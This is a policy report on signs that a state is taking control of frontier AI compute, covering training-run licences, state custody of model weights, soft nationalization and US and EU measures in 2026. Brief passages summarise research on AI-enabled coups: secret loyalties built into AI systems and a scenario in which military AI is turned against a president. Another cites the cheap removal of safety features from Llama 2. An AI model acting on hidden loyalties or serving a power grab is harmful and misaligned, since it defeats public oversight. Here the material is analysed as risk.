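# Signs that a state is taking control of frontier AI compute: training-run licences, government access to model weights, and algorithm registration

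## What would it mean for a state to capture frontier compute?

Frontier compute means the largest concentrations of the specialized chips that companies use to train and run the most capable AI models. A state captures frontier compute when it gains the final say over who may train, hold or run such models, whether or not it owns the companies that build them. This report uses "capture" neutrally, since some people want it and others dread it. It is distinct from regulatory capture, in which an industry influences its regulator to serve the industry's interests.

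Governments in the United States, China and the European Union now regulate advanced AI, and several of their measures could either protect the public or give officials final authority over the technology. Licences for large training runs, compulsory government access to model weights, and registration of algorithms with a state agency draw the most attention. None of these is a formal takeover, but a government could use them to go a long way towards control while companies kept their names and shareholders.

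### Training runs, FLOP and weights

A current AI model is a program that uses a very large set of numbers, called weights. A developer trains the model by feeding it vast quantities of text and other data in batches. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the model's predictions. The whole computation that produces the finished weights is called a training run.

Weights matter to a state because whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) cites a team that used one chip and $200 to remove the safety features from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights anyone could download.

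The size of a training run is a count of arithmetic steps. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers, and the total for a run is roughly:

chips × operations per second per chip × fraction of that speed achieved × seconds

The figures in this example come from Sastry and colleagues. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, can perform about 990 trillion floating-point operations per second, of which a real training run might achieve 30 per cent. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A cluster of 20,000 H100s could do that in about 39 days, and renting the chips would cost about $100 million at the cloud prices of the time.

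Between 2010 and 2023, the compute used in notable training runs doubled about every six months, while the compute a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips and linking them into bigger clusters, which made it more expensive to enter the field. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes such clusters as "available to only a handful of firms and states".

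Inference, or running a finished model, takes far less compute per answer than training does, but models give so many answers that Amazon's cloud business has put inference at about 90 per cent of its AI workload. A state that controls large clusters can therefore control the mass use of models as well as their training. It can't control every user this way, because a single copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips.

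### Why chips are easier to govern than data or ideas

Developers need data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues compare these inputs, together with the trained model that comes out, on four properties that affect how easily a government can get a grip:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others can detect it | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
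| Its holder can keep others out | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Others can measure it | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers make it | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

A frontier cluster is hard to hide. Twenty thousand H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking, and the biggest data centres need building permits and a large share of the local power supply. Only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Satellite images can reveal the building but not what the computers inside are doing, since most data centres also host ordinary computing. A state that wants to know about training runs needs reports from the owners or their customers, which notification duties can require.

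Chips are also easy to withhold. Their holder can cut the network link or the power, and a chip that one user is keeping busy is unavailable to others. Any number of people can use a published algorithm at once, and nobody can take it back after they have downloaded it. Because chips have a known speed, legislators can set a legal threshold as a number of operations, but nobody has an equivalent number for talent.

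The supply chain for AI chips is also concentrated, so a government can reach nearly everyone who trains frontier models by regulating a few firms. Taiwan's TSMC held about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and it depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre AI processors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the renting of compute outside China. The rules need not cover phones or laptops, since data-centre AI chips made up about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.

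Controlling frontier compute gives a state only temporary control over any particular AI ability, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to produce it. Some specialized models don't need frontier compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took under 10²³ FLOP to train. Developers may also learn to split a large training run across several sites, which would make it harder to control. But the strongest general models keep needing more compute, so the state would still have power over whoever is in the lead.

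Trained models are hard to control because someone can copy the weights and run them on a few chips without a regulator noticing. A state that wants lasting control therefore has a reason to care about weights as well as chips, and to act before the weights leave the developer.

### Who decides, not who owns

Japan's Nippon Steel owns US Steel, but the US government holds a special stake in the company, often called a golden share. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, recounts that the Trump administration used this stake to stop US Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, so the government rather than the owner decided whether the plant would close.

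The same split applies to frontier AI. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) emphasizes custody of the models, authority over their release, and "ultimate decision rights", and places seizure of a company at the far end of a continuum. Beijing, for example, can steer private labs through filing requirements, procurement, compute allocation and Communist Party channels, so it has less need to seize them. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) compares AI to nuclear technology, where governments sought to control strategic uses rather than own the physics.

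State control over frontier compute comes in five levels:

1. The state is informed. Under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, US developers had to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations.
2. The state tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluates models from companies that volunteer them.
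3. The state can block. In June 2026, as Fried of the Hudson Institute recounts, the US government temporarily placed export controls on the frontier models of Anthropic, the company behind Claude.
4. The state allocates. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) contains a proposal to sell the most advanced chips first, or even only, to a US-led public-private project.
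5. The state owns or operates. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, list Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as countries that already run public AI labs.

A government that receives reports or runs tests may know a great deal, but the company still decides whether to train a model and when to release it. At the third level, the state can block training or release, so the company needs its consent. Allocation goes further because the state can use it to get a model built, which a veto cannot do.

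States need not move through these levels in order, and the top level can give a state less control than it seems to. Switzerland's public lab gives it no say over what OpenAI or Google trains. A US government veto would apply to both companies without the government buying any shares.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that anyone can have the final say. It describes a frontier system as dependent on several links, including the model, the chips it runs on and the products built on it, which are in different countries and controlled by different parties. That description is fair, so capture will usually be partial. But a state can still have a veto if it controls one link that nobody can work around, and advanced chips come close to being such a link.

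### Soft nationalization

Cheng and Katzke (2024) named this gradual kind of control in *Soft Nationalization*. They expected the US government to use one policy lever after another as its national security concerns grew, gaining influence over the labs without taking full ownership. They were arguing against a popular forecast that it would gather all frontier AI into a new Manhattan Project. They list thirteen groups of levers, each ranging from mild to severe. The levers for compute start with compulsory reporting, followed by export controls, caps on how much one project may use, permits for buying or using advanced chips, central allocation, and finally state ownership of the big clusters.

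Cheng and Katzke considered outright takeover a last resort. Frontier labs belong to, or depend on, some of the largest companies in the world. Nvidia alone was worth about $3 trillion when they wrote, and they saw no feasible legal or financial way for the government to buy it. They also expected policymakers to fear that the United States would lose its lead if competition ended. Most importantly, they thought the government could probably get what it wanted through lesser measures. They did not rule out a takeover, and in one of their invented scenarios the government buys a biotech start-up after its AI makes it easy to design deadly viruses. Their prediction applies less to a small firm with one alarming product than to the largest companies.

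Two years later The Cairo Review described American policy in much the same terms, saying that formal nationalization was still distant but soft nationalization was "already underway".

The term "soft nationalization" covers too much, however. One reader of the essay pointed out that most industries face considerable regulation without anyone thinking them nationalized, and a co-author agreed that the term was a poor name for many of the individual levers, especially monitoring and oversight. A reporting duty is therefore weak evidence of capture, and distinguishing capture from ordinary regulation takes more exact tests.

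### Why people watch for the signs

Some fear that a few officials could use the most advanced AI to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. AI that surpassed top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking would weaken that check, because a leader could replace those people with systems loyal only to the leader. Someone could also build hidden loyalties into AI systems that the armed forces later use, or a small group could keep the strongest capabilities for itself.

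Capture of compute bears most directly on that last danger. If a government merged the frontier projects into one, for security or to pool chips, the merged project might lead everyone else by many years. A head of state could then demand private access on national-security grounds, and no outside body would have the expertise to audit the result. In an illustrative scenario by Davidson and colleagues, the US government centralizes frontier AI and compute in 2030, and the project's director later seizes power by turning the military's own AI systems against the president.

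The most serious difficulty with using this argument against the state is that company leaders could do much the same. Davidson and colleagues accept this, and rate leaders within AI projects as the greatest risk for hidden loyalties, since a chief executive could order an AI workforce to build them in without any other human knowing. They want governments to increase oversight of frontier projects, with technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. Their argument is therefore a reason to oppose the upper levels of control, where the state allocates all the compute or runs the only project, but to support the lower ones, because a government that knows nothing about training runs cannot check a company.

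A state could also abuse its control in more ordinary ways, without a coup or superhuman AI. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (October 2026) argues that the US executive can impose heavy sanctions on an AI company without a specific statute, fixed thresholds or published reasons. Any administration could use that latitude against a company whose models it finds "too woke" or "biased". This worry begins at the third level, when officials gain the power to block.

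People who favour public control point to the power that private companies already have. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* quotes the political analyst Ian Bremmer's view that technology companies "exercise a form of sovereignty" over digital space, and adds that the leading labs understand their systems better than regulators do. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it "in the hands of oligarchs". Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, takes as a model the Tennessee Valley Authority, through which the US government expanded public control over hydroelectric power. Kim also reports proposals for golden shares, which would let governments veto company decisions when public safety is at stake.

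Schneier and Sanders propose that the United States take over OpenAI and Anthropic if the financial markets reject them. They say the founders of both companies feared unrestrained corporate development of AI, but market incentives then turned the labs into the kind of company the founders had feared. Under the proposal, research would go to something like the national laboratories, overseen by Congress, and computing would become a locally or regionally owned utility, like water or electricity. They expect this to produce models accountable to the public instead of shareholders, and to end competing training runs meant to excite investors.

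Thierer replies that public control would make AI political. Officials would choose which firms to support, which technical approaches to pursue and which uses to allow, and companies would put their effort into pleasing them. Thierer cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed that regulators come to identify the public interest with the companies they supervise. Kahn later ran the board that set US airline routes and prices, and concluded that the only effective remedy was to abolish it. AI poses a further danger that airlines did not, because its products are information, and the pressure that kept a steel plant open could also affect what a chatbot may tell its users.

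The objection is strong against a stake controlled by the president and weaker against the arrangement Schneier and Sanders describe, which would divide authority between Congress and regional utilities. Its force therefore depends largely on which part of the state would make the decisions and who could overrule them. The Schneier and Sanders plan would also leave most of the frontier outside government ownership. Google and Meta would stay private. Schneier and Sanders also say that free and Chinese models trail the leading labs by only a few months. A government that bought OpenAI and Anthropic would still need control over the chips to have the final say over frontier AI.

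## How can a sign of capture be told from ordinary regulation?

A measure is evidence of capture only if it is more likely when a state seeks control than when it regulates for safety. Reports on large training runs, safety tests and some power to stop a dangerous release do little to tell the two apart, because a government would probably start with them whether it wanted the final say over frontier AI or cared only about safety.

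### Diagnostic evidence

Intelligence analysts call evidence diagnostic when it helps them choose between explanations. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) gives the example of a fever. A doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but can infer little about which illness it is, because so many illnesses cause fever. Similarly, a duty to report large training runs is weak evidence of capture, because a state that is only regulating AI may impose one too.

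The book's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* turns this into a procedure. The analyst lists all the reasonable explanations, then takes one piece of evidence at a time and asks how probable it would be if each explanation were true. Most people instead pick a favourite explanation and collect support for it. Someone sure that Washington is taking over the AI labs can collect many hearings, tests and reporting rules as evidence, even though an ordinary regulator would also have produced them.

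The procedure has a mixed record. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, gave 50 British intelligence analysts a made-up case in which they had to judge which of four tribes a detainee belonged to, using twelve clues and the size of each tribe. Half the analysts had trained in Heuer's method and had to use it. The trained half were better at spotting which clues were useful, but the untrained half gave slightly more accurate probabilities. Mandel and colleagues fault the method for ignoring evidence that supports an explanation, and for not prompting analysts to consider how common each possibility was to begin with. Heuer's question is still the right one to ask, but probability theory is a better way to combine the answers.

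### A worked example with invented numbers

The likelihood ratio compares how probable a sign is under two explanations:

likelihood ratio = probability of the sign under capture ÷ probability of the sign under ordinary regulation

A ratio of 1 means that the sign is useless for telling the two apart. The further the ratio is above 1, the more the sign favours capture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives "Bayes factor" as another name for it. To update a belief, an observer states it as odds and multiplies:

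odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an observer starts with a 10 per cent probability that a state is seeking capture, which is odds of 1 to 9. A legislator then introduces a bill requiring a licence for large training runs. Such a bill is 80 per cent likely under capture and 50 per cent likely under ordinary regulation, so it is 1.6 times as likely under capture. The odds become 1.6 to 9, and the probability rises to about 15 per cent.

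Suppose instead that the state compels developers to hand their model weights to a security agency, with no limit on what the agency may do with them. This is 40 per cent likely under capture and 4 per cent likely under ordinary regulation, a ratio of 10. In a group of 1,000 states where 100 seek capture, 40 of those 100 would demand the weights, and so would 36 of the 900 that merely regulate. So 40 of the 76 states that demand weights would be seeking capture, and the probability of capture rises from 10 per cent to about 53 per cent. Even a state seeking capture is less likely to demand weights than to introduce a licence bill, but the demand is much stronger evidence because ordinary regulators rarely make it.

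If both signs appear and are independent, the observer can multiply their ratios. That gives 16, odds of 16 to 9, and a probability of 64 per cent. The signs are independent if, among states with the same aim, those with a licence bill are no more likely than the others to demand weights. This is rarely true, since one scare, one minister or one statute can produce both measures. Suppose a state that demands weights also has a licence bill 95 per cent of the time under capture and 90 per cent of the time under ordinary regulation. The bill then adds a ratio of only about 1.06, and the two signs together give 54 per cent, barely more than the demand for weights alone. For the same reason, several alarming clauses in one law are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent signs.

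The starting probability matters as much as the signs. The weights rule would raise a starting probability of 1 per cent to only 9 per cent, but it would raise 30 per cent to 81 per cent, so two people can agree about every sign and still disagree about whether the state is taking control. Ideally the starting probability would come from a base rate, which is how often states that began to regulate a strategic technology went on to take control of it, but there are too few comparable cases to estimate this reliably.

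Nobody knows the true likelihoods either, but an observer can often set bounds on their ratio. If the ratio for the weights rule is between 4 and 20, a starting probability of capture of 10 per cent rises to between 31 and 69 per cent. The calculation is better for ranking signs than for estimating a probability.

The example also includes only two explanations, and there are usually more. Officials may act in a panic, to punish a company they dislike, or to gain something to trade in a negotiation. A panicked measure can look just like capture but end within a month.

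### Six tests

Six questions help to separate capture from ordinary regulation:

1. Can a company refuse without penalty?
2. Does the power apply before training, or only before release?
3. Does the state keep the weights or direct the chips?
4. Are the criteria published and the same for all?
5. Can a court review decisions?
6. Does the power expire?

Two American measures from June 2026, issued ten days apart, illustrate the difference. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their strongest models before release. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*,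 the company would need a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use them.

On the first test the two measures look like opposites. Under the order, companies choose whether to take part, and one clause says that nothing in the scheme authorizes compulsory licensing, whereas Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. A penalty is weak evidence of capture because every compulsory safety rule has one. The lack of a penalty can be more misleading. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on 26 June another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. That developer had just seen Anthropic switch off two models because of a letter. In September six companies signed a safety accord with the White House that, according to Infosecurity Magazine's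 *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. It is more useful to look at what happened to a company that refused.

The second test is when the state can intervene. Power over training points more strongly to capture than power over release, because it lets officials decide which models exist at all, not just who gets a finished model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two bills that show the difference. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or what goes into developing them.

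The SAFE AI Act therefore looks more like capture on this test, although its purpose is safety. But a careful regulator has reason to act early, because a developer can use a dangerous model internally, or have it stolen, without ever releasing it. A release licence can also affect training, since few companies would pay for a frontier training run if they might not be allowed to sell the result.

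Whether the state keeps the weights or directs the chips is probably the most informative of the six. An inspector needs access to a model only long enough to test it, and doesn't need to keep a copy or decide who gets chips. The limits in Executive Order 14409 suggest ordinary testing, because the government gets access for up to 30 days before a model goes to other trusted partners, with conditions on confidentiality, use and disclosure.

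A state can get much of the benefit of a model by being a customer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), three days after the order, Trump told national security agencies to work with companies to make the best models widely available to their staff. Buying access lets those agencies use the models but gives them no say over anyone else's use. Government custody of weights is not always a sign of capture, because a government might store them in a secure building to protect them from foreign spies. In that case, the test is whether the law limits what the government may do with them.

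A safety regulator has good reason to publish its criteria, since companies can only follow rules they know about. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models. Lutnick's letter is at the other extreme, because it applied to one company and gave no reason for the restrictions. Executive Order 14409 falls in between, because any developer may join the scheme, but the director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities.

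A government can have innocent reasons to keep a benchmark secret, since publishing it would show attackers which abilities to look for and let developers train their models to pass. Equal treatment can mean less than it appears to in an industry this small, because legislators can write a general threshold that only two companies exceed. The answer may also change over time. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that one-off decisions become precedents, which can add up to a rule that nobody had the chance to comment on.

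Court review means that officials don't have the last word. Anthropic's draft bill contains a strong version. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, only a federal judge could suspend a model, and only if there were an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic would have to obey this law, so it has an interest in a high threshold. Executive Order 14409, by contrast, creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, but most executive orders include that disclaimer, so it is weak evidence of capture.

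A right to sue can also be of little use in practice. The government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, which is sooner than most lawsuits are decided. Judges tend to defer to the executive on national security, and a company that will need the same officials' approval for its next model has good reason not to sue them.

Expiry is the weakest test, because ordinary safety laws rarely have an end date, and people don't see a permanent medicines law as a sign that the state has captured the drug industry. An emergency power with no end date is more worrying. Lutnick imposed the licence requirement "until further notice", but it lasted less than three weeks. A 90-day limit would have looked more reassuring and might have kept the models offline for longer. Lifting the controls did not remove the legal authority behind them, so whether the measure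 has ended and whether the power has ended are separate questions. An expiry date can also mislead, because legislators can keep renewing a power.

These answers aren't independent either. Lutnick's letter does badly on penalties, published criteria and expiry partly because it was an emergency order to a single company, and such an order would do badly on them whatever the motive. The letter also left the weights with Anthropic.

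### Proposed, enacted, enforced

Evidence gets stronger as a measure moves from proposal to law to use against a real company. Proposals are weak evidence because a single member of Congress can introduce a bill, and what that member wants may be far from what the government wants. Most bills never become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the floor of the House. The MONITOR and SAFE AI bills are also only proposals.

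An enacted measure gives officials a power they may never use. Enforcement shows that they are willing to use it and how a company responds, so it is the strongest of the three. But one case doesn't show that officials will enforce the measure again.

Measures don't always go through these stages in order. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and existing export regulations, so nobody had to propose or pass a new measure in 2026. Mondaq calls the use of those rules on an AI model novel, and Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, calls the controls unprecedented in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anyone watching only the new bills would have missed the most forceful step of the year. Bills can even lag behind practice. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect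 formalize what the Trump administration was already doing.

### What secrecy can hide

Before India's nuclear tests in 1998, American intelligence agencies reported no indication that India would test in the near term. Heuer thought they had treated an unproven hypothesis as a disproved one. Before writing that there is no evidence of something, an analyst should ask whether evidence would be visible if it were true.

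Commerce did not publish Lutnick's letter. The public found out about it because Anthropic could not screen users by nationality at short notice and turned the models off for everyone. Bloomberg later saw a copy. If a company had been able to comply quietly, outsiders might not have noticed.

In the invented example, seeing no transfer of weights lowers the probability of capture from 10 per cent to about 6.5 per cent, as long as any transfer would be visible. If a state seeking capture would hide the transfer half the time, seeing none lowers the probability only to about 8.5 per cent.

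Secrecy is an ambiguous sign of capture. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The classified benchmark may explain why some of the contents are secret, but it doesn't explain why the White House won't disclose the start date.

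Heuer also advised analysts to look for things that should have happened but haven't. A government preparing to run frontier models itself would need money for staff and secure computers. Executive Order 14409 relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the cybersecurity clearinghouse the order directs it to set up. This is modest evidence against capture, since a government can hide spending in a classified budget.

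## How would licensing of large training runs be recognised?

A state licenses large training runs if it is illegal to start one without official approval. The quickest test is what happens if the agency never replies. Under a notification rule the developer can train the model anyway, but under a licence it has to wait. At the start of December 2026 neither the United States nor the European Union required a training licence, though several American proposals contained parts of one. A law could have much the same effect without using the word "licence".

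### How a training licence would work

A licensing law needs a threshold that determines which models require a licence. Legislators can base it on the size of the training run, the cost of the computing or the size of the company. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, combines training-run size and company size. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties fall only on developers that also have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years.

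Before the run, the developer would then apply for a licence by filing a plan that gives the number of chips, their location, the length of the run, the security around the weights and the abilities it expects the model to have. Officials could not test the model, as they can before a release, so they would have to rely on the plan, the company's record and its earlier models. That leaves more room for judgement and favouritism, because it is hard to prove an official wrong about a model that nobody has built.

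An official who approves a run can attach conditions, such as a cap on total operations or pauses at fixed points for safety tests. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, comes closest to this. Hashim and colleagues quote a clause that would let CAISI make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Compute is the easiest input to measure, so CAISI could probably use the clause to cap FLOP.

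Compute use is fairly simple to inspect. A data centre's logs record which chips ran and for how long, and its electricity use provides a cross-check. Inspectors don't need the model's weights for this, so a demand for a copy as part of a compute inspection would be a warning sign.

The size of the penalty shows whether a rule is meant to stop anyone. Renting 100,000 chips at an assumed $2 per chip-hour costs about $4.8 million a day. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a large developer that trained a model without its registration on file would be fined $10,000 a day, or about 0.2 per cent of that. A company in a hurry could accept the fine as a cost of training. Defying an emergency order under the same bill would cost up to $10 million a day, about twice the daily rental of the chips.

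The last step is revocation, where the relevant clauses cover notice, hearings and what happens to the weights. When an ordinary regulator withdraws a licence, the developer must stop the run but keeps the partly trained model. If the state may take over the run or the weights when a licence ends, it can use revocation to acquire models.

### The threshold arithmetic

Suppose a developer uses 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 30 per cent of full speed for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds. The run then takes:

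100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This run passes 10²⁵ FLOP on its fourth day and 10²⁶ on its 39th. A developer needs about 43,000 such chips to reach 10²⁶ in 90 days, and about 4,300 to reach 10²⁵. A licence threshold of 10²⁶ would therefore cover only the few companies with the largest clusters, while a threshold of 10²⁵ would also cover many with smaller clusters.

The 30 per cent utilisation figure is the weak point in the calculation. A developer with 43,000 chips reaches the 10²⁶ threshold at 30 per cent utilisation but only about 8.4 × 10²⁵ at 25 per cent, so a company near the threshold has a reason to report a low figure. If the law counted the chips' maximum speed instead, the total for the example run would be 7.8 × 10²⁶, more than three times the total at 30 per cent.

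Inspectors can check a compute figure based on the chips by calculating it again from the model's size and training data. Training a standard model in which every weight takes part in every step takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with a trillion weights that trains on 39 trillion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the two counts differ widely, somebody has misreported the chips, the model or the data.

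The law also has to define a single run, or a developer could split the example run into three stages of about 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and stay under the threshold in each. The FRONTIER Act prevents this by adding later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are further training of an existing model, to the original total. Its definition does not mention the computing a developer uses to generate training text for a new model with an older one.

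Better algorithms create a bigger problem. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 2.6 × 10²⁵ in two years, well below the American threshold. The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires officials to take such advances into account but lets them only raise the threshold. That stops an agency from extending its reach to smaller developers, which is reassuring to anyone worried about regulatory capture, but it also stops the agency from lowering the threshold as dangerous models come to need less compute.

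If a threshold is set in dollars, the amount of compute needed to reach it rises as computing gets cheaper. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, covers systems whose training cost more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In 2023, $100 million paid for roughly the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train GPT-4. If a dollar buys twice as much compute every two years, the same sum will pay for about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2027.

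### Notification, release licences and charters

Notification, a training licence, a release licence and a company charter can all appear in a newspaper as "licensing AI". They differ in what officials decide:

| Measure | What officials decide | If the agency never replies | Documents that reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Nothing | The run goes ahead | A reporting form with no approval step |
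| Training licence | Whether a run may start | The chips wait | An application form asking about a future run; staff to review it |
| Release licence | Whether a finished model may reach users | The developer has a model it can't sell | Test standards; a list of approved models |
| Charter | Whether a company may be in the business | The company can't operate | Rules on ownership and boards; renewal dates |

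Bill text is the best place to start, but searching it for the word "license" is unreliable. The FRONTIER Act often uses the word for the independent organizations that would assess developers, and never for a training run. The bill also requires companies to register, in a clause that resembles a training licence. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee. This is a register of companies rather than a licence because the statement covers only the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, not the model, and the bill gives officials no power to refuse it.

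Draft regulations usually specify details that a bill leaves open, including the deadline for a decision and whether a training run is approved if officials don't respond in time. A licence granted by default after 30 days is close to a notification requirement, whereas officials can block a run without giving a reason if the review has no deadline.

Forms can appear before the rules that use them. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, US agencies generally have to publish a planned information request and invite comments before they send it to ten or more people or companies. A rule that applies to a whole industry counts as reaching ten even if the industry is smaller. An observer could therefore expect to see a draft application for a general training licence months before anyone had to fill it in. A letter to one company needs no such notice, so draft forms would not reveal a requirement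 imposed that way.

An agency's budget shows whether it could handle licence applications. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that one proposed release gate would bind only in proportion to CAISI's capacity, since the agency would need staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. A June 2026 House draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A request for licensing officers would point to licensing, but this money alone would not, because CAISI's main work under the draft would be voluntary standards and testing. An understaffed licensing office is also worrying, because a backlog can hold up a training run without anyone deciding to refuse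 it.

### From the 2023 proposals to notification in Europe

Licensing entered the mainstream debate through the AI industry. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI efforts above a certain scale of capabilities and be able to revoke the licences. Altman thought compute would be the easiest threshold to use, though perhaps not the best. Two months later Anderljung and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, set out a sequence that began with safety standards, registration and reporting, with licences for deployment or large training runs as a possible later step. They warned that requiring licences for the models of the time could burden developers disproportionately to the risk.

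Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the US Commerce Department about current and planned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including their security measures, who held the weights and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because even a small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. Companies also had to report large computing clusters, but the order did not give officials the power to refuse a run.

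The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industry and direct scarce goods to national defence. The order used the survey power. The same reporting duty would have been a much stronger sign of capture if the order had used the power to direct goods. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a detailed rule requiring quarterly reports. But a president can revoke such an order, and President Trump did so on 20 January 2025, before the rule was final.

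The campaign group ControlAI proposed that developers should need a licence for training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. This is a stronger power than the American order contained, and the threshold is a tenth of the order's.

The EU has used the same 10²⁵ figure since its AI Act took effect, but to require notification rather than a licence. A general-purpose model above the threshold is presumed to carry "systemic risk", meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers usually know before training begins because they book chips well in advance. They can argue that their model is not dangerous despite its size. If the Commission disagrees, the model stays on its list and the developer must test it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep it secure.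 The developer can continue training throughout this process.

This notification duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's powers to enforce it began a year later, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also tell a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The EU has therefore reached the level at which the state can block a model, but only after training and under published rules, with appeal to the EU's courts. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, whereas the FRONTIER Act allows it only to be raised.

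In the United States, support for licences faded. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes OpenAI's open advocacy of licensing and a later shift in which the federal government worried about overregulation and opposed state laws on frontier AI. The idea returned in 2026 as "pacing", which means slowing the arrival of the most capable systems. The debate was then about how fast developers should be allowed to go, as well as who should be allowed to train. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing.

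### The American proposals of 2026

None of the American proposals is a complete training licence, and they differ most in when officials could step in.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require a licence to release a model. Hashim and colleagues say independent organizations would do the testing. A company could still train a model and use it internally without a licence. The bill would put into law a practice that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls de facto licensing.

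Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Developers increasingly use their newest models to build the next ones, so if CAISI can delay internal use, it can slow the next training run without licensing it. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of the bill would take effect 18 months after enactment, but the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt models would start almost immediately.

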